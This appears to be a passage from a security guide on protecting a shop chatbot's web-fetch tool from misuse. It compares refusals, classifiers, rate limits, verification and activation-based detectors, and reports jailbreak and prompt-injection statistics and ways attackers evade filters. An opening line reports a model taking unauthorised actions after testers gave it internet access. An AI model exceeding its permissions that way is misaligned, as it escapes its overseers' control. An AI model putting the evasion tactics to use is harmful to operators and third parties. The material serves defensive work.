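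*Building Browser Agents* (2025) recommends limiting an agent to the sites its task requires. That is easy for an agent that copies customer records between two business systems, but no short list of sites will work for one that compares prices across the web. Testers sometimes need open access too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

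If the shop's assistant must be able to read any public page, the shop can run the fetcher outside its private network with no credentials, or use a fetching tool its model provider runs. A hostile customer then can't use the fetcher to open the stock page or steal the service account's credentials. They can still use it to send requests to other people's servers from an address that isn't theirs. A list of allowed hosts can't prevent this, because the fetcher must be able to reach any public host.

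## Can the application recognise and refuse misuse?

The furniture shop has to judge the requests themselves if it lets its fetcher open any public page. It can examine the wording of a message, track the number and cost of messages, or check the tool calls the model writes. The table rates seven defences by what each one examines, but the ratings don't come from a comparative test.

| Defence | Reaching internal systems | Origin masking | Inference theft |
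|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | Sometimes | Rarely | If the system prompt limits the topic |
| Safety classifiers | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Purpose checks | Rarely | If the page is clearly off-topic | Often |
| Rate limits | Rarely, since one request may be enough | Bulk traffic only | Bulk use only |
| Verification of each request | Automated attacks only | Automated attacks only | Adapters, but not a person typing |
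| Spending caps | No | No | Limit the loss |
| Tool-call monitoring | Usually | Bulk traffic and odd destinations | Only if the work uses tools |

### Why a harmless coding question gets through

A customer asks the shop's assistant for a Python function that sorts dates. The model provider has no objection to this request, because it sells the model partly for coding. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and also advertises the model's coding. A programmer could legitimately send the same request from their own paid account, so nothing in the wording marks it as inference theft.

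A safety classifier is a program, often a small model, that estimates how likely a message or reply is to be harmful. OpenAI combines classifiers with the refusals it trains into its models and with later detection of misuse. These layers could stop a customer who asks the assistant to attack someone's website. They have much less information for judging a request to read a page at an internal address, because the provider doesn't know which pages the shop keeps private.

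OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. But all the shop's customers reach the model through the shop's account. Unless the shop tells the provider which messages came from which customer, a flag on that account could make the assistant stricter with everyone.

### Jailbreak resistance in late 2026

The strongest models have become much harder to jailbreak. 0DIN, a security group that tests models against known attacks, found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum, because the testers lost access when Anthropic withdrew the model in June 2026. In OpenAI's own tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

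Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports another OpenAI result that is closer to the shop's situation. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resisting direct attempts to override its higher-ranking instructions and 97.13% for resisting indirect attempts. On such a model, an instruction to discuss only furniture should hold up well against a customer who tries to override it in the chat. This resistance doesn't help if the operator never wrote the instruction, and the customer can also switch to the less protected indirect route.

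These percentages don't give the odds for an attacker who keeps trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 26 attempts if each has an 8.5% chance of success, but only a 0.26% chance if each has a 0.01% chance. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't. A model that refuses a message once will probably refuse it again, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than these figures suggest.

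An attacker who has a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different requests, may also need only one attempt. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts working with the UK AI Security Institute found one that got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited content for every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied. Anyone who obtained that jailbreak before OpenAI blocked it could have skipped the trial and error.

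Providers can block a known jailbreak quite effectively. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that stops the jailbreak behind the June withdrawal "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers only one known jailbreak, so it is a poor guide to how the model would handle a new one.

Resistance to jailbreaks also varies by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says the team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The speaker attributes the gap to companies investing in protection for a narrow set of subjects. A shop's rule about furniture falls outside that set, so enforcing it depends on how well the model follows system prompts in general.

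### What counts as a success?

Two tests can give the same model very different scores because they define success differently. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The researchers made hundreds of thousands of attempts, using four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. They counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judge models classified it as one. Requiring only one judge would have produced at least as many successes from the same replies, and probably more.

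PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests whether attackers can achieve a concrete goal in a company's workflow, such as stealing data, and it uses fixed checks instead of a judge's opinion. Fixed checks suit the shop's worry about its stock page because whether the assistant fetched the page is a yes-or-no question.

When a researcher claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic disputed that the examples showed a real jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. In September 2026, it reported finding no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which doesn't rule out less severe ones. A jailbreak that only made a furniture chatbot write Python for free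 would probably rank very low on any scale designed around dangerous uses.

The number of attacks in a test can also mislead. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that many successful attacks may be one attack repeated. In the research Zorz covers, training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best score yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes from the same system card that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. They could both be right if the model improved on one test and got worse on others. An operator therefore learns more by testing its own application, with its own system prompt and tools, than by comparing published scores.

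### Does the message fit the shop's purpose?

Unlike a safety classifier, a purpose check tests whether a message relates to the application's job. The shop can build a crude one from software it already has, because the application compares each message with the shop's documents before it calls the model. In the earlier example, the returns policy scored 0.96 against the question about a split table leg. If the best document scores close to zero, the message probably isn't about furniture, and the code can send a fixed reply without paying for a model call.

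This check rejects some legitimate messages and accepts some misuse. Many honest customers begin with "Hi, can you help me?", which resembles none of the shop's documents. A message that is partly about furniture can score well and still ask for unrelated work. A small language model would handle both cases better, but it adds a cost to every message, and an attacker can try to mislead it too.

Checking the reply is sometimes easier than checking the request. A furniture assistant almost never needs to write code, so the application can withhold any reply that contains it. The shop has already paid for that reply, but the user gets nothing from it and has little reason to continue. Limiting the length of replies also makes the assistant slow to use for long tasks, such as translating a novel.

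Purpose checks do little to protect the internal network, because a request for the stock page can look just like one for assembly instructions.

### False alarms at a busy chatbot

A filter that seems accurate can still flag far more honest customers than attackers, because attackers are rare. The numbers in this example are invented. A busy chatbot receives 20,000 messages a day, of which 20 are hostile. Its filter catches 95% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones:

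hostile messages flagged: 20 × 0.95 = 19

honest messages flagged: 19,980 × 0.01 ≈ 200

Only about 9% of the flagged messages are hostile. If an honest customer sends five messages and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the flagged honest messages to about 20 a day, still roughly one for every attack caught.

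An attacker whose message is blocked can reword it and try again, while a customer with a broken table may give up. The shop can reduce this harm by using a milder response than refusal. For example, the assistant could answer a flagged message from the shop's documents with the web fetcher switched off. Most honest customers wouldn't notice, and an attacker would lose the tool they wanted.

Model providers face the same trade-off. When Anthropic tested its coding tool with cybersecurity requests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. But a newer system can improve on both counts. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's classifiers still blocked some legitimate uses but raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

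### A comparison of guardrails from 2024

Cohen and colleagues, who extracted most of a medical chatbot's documents in 2024, also considered how an operator might have stopped them. They rated six guardrails by reasoning about each one, without testing any. They expected five of the six to make document extraction harder:

- **Throttling** limits how many messages a user can send, but an attacker can spread the work over many users.
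- **Similarity thresholds** keep the search from returning documents that have little to do with the message. An attacker can still craft messages that score highly enough.
- **Size limits** leave less room for a jailbreak, though attackers can look for shorter ones.
- **Human review** can catch suspicious messages and leaked records, but people get tired and can't spot disguised text.
- **Sanitisation** uses classifiers to find risky messages and replies. Attackers can adapt their wording to evade them.

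None of the five would prevent extraction. One of the paper's extraction methods used 800 target vectors. If throttling limited each account to 20 messages a day and each vector took one message, a user with one account would need 40 days, while an attacker with 40 accounts would need one day.

Cohen and colleagues rated the sixth guardrail, access control, as useless against extraction. They use the term for rules on who can add documents to the store, which can keep out planted instructions. Their comparison doesn't cover rules on who can read each document, which would protect the shop better.

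The researchers concluded that throttling, thresholds, size limits and sanitisation together would make attacks harder with almost no effect on honest users, if the operator configured them well. They thought human review was better suited to applications that assist people than to those that replace them. With human review, staff running the hypothetical chatbot would have to read 20,000 messages a day.

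### Detecting attacks from inside the model

A customer can keep rewording a message, so some researchers look for signs of an attack in the model's internal activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. In *CONTROLNET*, Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a firewall that uses activations to protect retrieval-augmented applications.

The firewall first records the activations for a set of legitimate questions from each type of user, such as the doctors and accountants in a hospital. When a new question *q* arrives, it adds up the squared distances between that question's activations, *f*(*q*), and those of the recorded questions *q*ⱼ:

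shift(*q*) = Σⱼ |*f*(*q*) − *f*(*q*ⱼ)|²

A large shift suggests the question is unlike anything this type of user normally asks. The firewall can then reject the question or adjust the model's activations to steer it away from a harmful answer.

Yao and colleagues tested the firewall against five kinds of attack on three open models that are small by current standards (7 to 8 billion parameters). They measured detection mainly by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless question. Random guessing would give 0.5. The firewall averaged 0.974 and never fell below 0.909.

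The firewall did worst on the test most like the shop's problem, in which a user with one role asks for documents meant for another. It classified only 67% to 72% of questions correctly, although its AUROC was 0.909 to 0.915. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between different roles' documents. A badly chosen cut-off may also have contributed, because accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the cut-off.

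The researchers also replaced five words in each attack with synonyms. This hardly affected most results, but it lowered the AUROC by more than 0.1 for attempts to extract private data. A determined customer could rewrite the whole message, so the test probably understates how much rewording can help an attacker.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, went further and skipped the layers of a model where they detected signs of a jailbreak. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without its safety training, so that its own refusals wouldn't affect the result. If the invented chatbot mishandled 6% of its honest messages, that would be about 1,200 a day.

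The furniture shop couldn't install either system while it rents its model, because the provider doesn't give customers access to the model's activations. Providers can monitor activations themselves, as OpenAI does with the classifiers for cybersecurity abuse it added with GPT-5.6. Those classifiers are meant to detect dangerous requests rather than questions that would be unusual at a furniture shop. Yao and colleagues also caution that their firewall doesn't directly apply to large networks of agents, especially those using the Model Context Protocol.

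### Limiting messages and money

The shop can enforce a rate limit by counting messages, without having to understand them. A customer choosing a sofa doesn't need 500 replies an hour, so a limit well above normal use rarely affects honest customers. But the shop has to decide whose messages to count together. Limits per network address failed in the Vercel incident because the traffic came through thousands of home connections, and limits per account fail when an attacker can register more accounts.

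Verification is meant to confirm that a request comes from a person using the shop's website, not a program. Vercel argues that picture puzzles no longer work for this, because AI models can solve them. Its own product examines signals from the visitor's browser without showing a puzzle, and the server checks the result before calling the model.

How often the check runs matters as much as how good it is. If defeating it costs an attacker *B* and each success allows *n* replies, the cost per stolen reply is *B*/*n*. Checking every request keeps *n* at 1, while checking only at the start of each visit can let *n* reach the thousands, which brings the cost per reply close to zero.

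The resale price limits how much the attacker can spend on defeating a check. A reply from Vercel's documentation bot cost about half a cent, so an attacker reselling it at 5% to 10% of the list price would get 0.03 to 0.05 cents. A check that costs more than that to defeat makes reselling unprofitable. For an agent whose replies cost $2 each, the attacker could spend 10 to 20 cents on every check. Vercel says that beating a check on every call isn't worthwhile even at high prices, but it gives no figure for beating its own.

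Verification doesn't stop a person who types requests into the chat window. A customer who wants one Python function passes the check, and so does one who asks for the stock page.

A spending cap limits the shop's losses when the other checks fail, but it can also make the assistant unavailable to everyone. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a message with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost 4.4 cents. A cap of $100 a day would cover about 2,270 such messages. At the peak rate of the Vercel incident, an attacker would use them up in less than two minutes, leaving honest customers without the assistant for the rest of the day.

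Smaller caps for each session or account make this harder, because one heavy user reaches their own cap before using up the shop's daily budget. The shop could also reserve part of that budget for customers who have logged in and bought something, because an attacker can't create those accounts for free.

### Monitoring tool calls

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that operators should expect some attacks to succeed and monitor the whole application for signs of them. Their model is endpoint detection and response, in which security staff continuously watch a company's computers and react to intrusions. For 14 categories of threat, they set out what an operator should record and which patterns should raise suspicion. Several of their signals would suit the furniture shop:

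- how many tool calls a single message causes
- how long each tool takes and what it costs
- how far a user's costs exceed the normal level without a matching rise in completed tasks
- a sudden run of messages that are nearly identical

It is a position paper, so it argues for monitoring and doesn't measure how many attacks these signals would catch. They would probably expose an adapter that relays thousands of questions, or a customer who has the fetcher open hundreds of pages. But a customer who opens the stock page once would trigger only one tool call that uses few resources, just like an honest customer who wants assembly instructions, so the useful signal there is the address in the call.

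An internal address is much easier to recognise than a clever prompt. An attacker can ask for the stock page in many ways, but every successful request must end in a tool call whose address leads to the stock system. The code can check whether that address is private without interpreting the prompt. The check also causes almost no false alarms, because honest customers have no reason to open an internal page.

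The check has to run before the fetch, because a later alert could not prevent the theft of credentials. The shop should record the attempt even if a network rule already blocks the connection, because the session is worth investigating. The record should include where the address came from, because the customer is the likely attacker if they typed it but may have known nothing about it if it came from a web page that the assistant had read.

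Origin masking is harder to detect because the address is an ordinary public one. The shop can look for destinations that have nothing to do with furniture, or for long runs of requests to one website. It can also limit requests by destination, not only by customer. If the fetcher opens at most ten pages an hour from any unfamiliar site, an attacker with 40 accounts can't send that site more traffic than an attacker with one. But a single visit to an unfamiliar website produces the same tool call whether an honest customer or an attacker asked for it.
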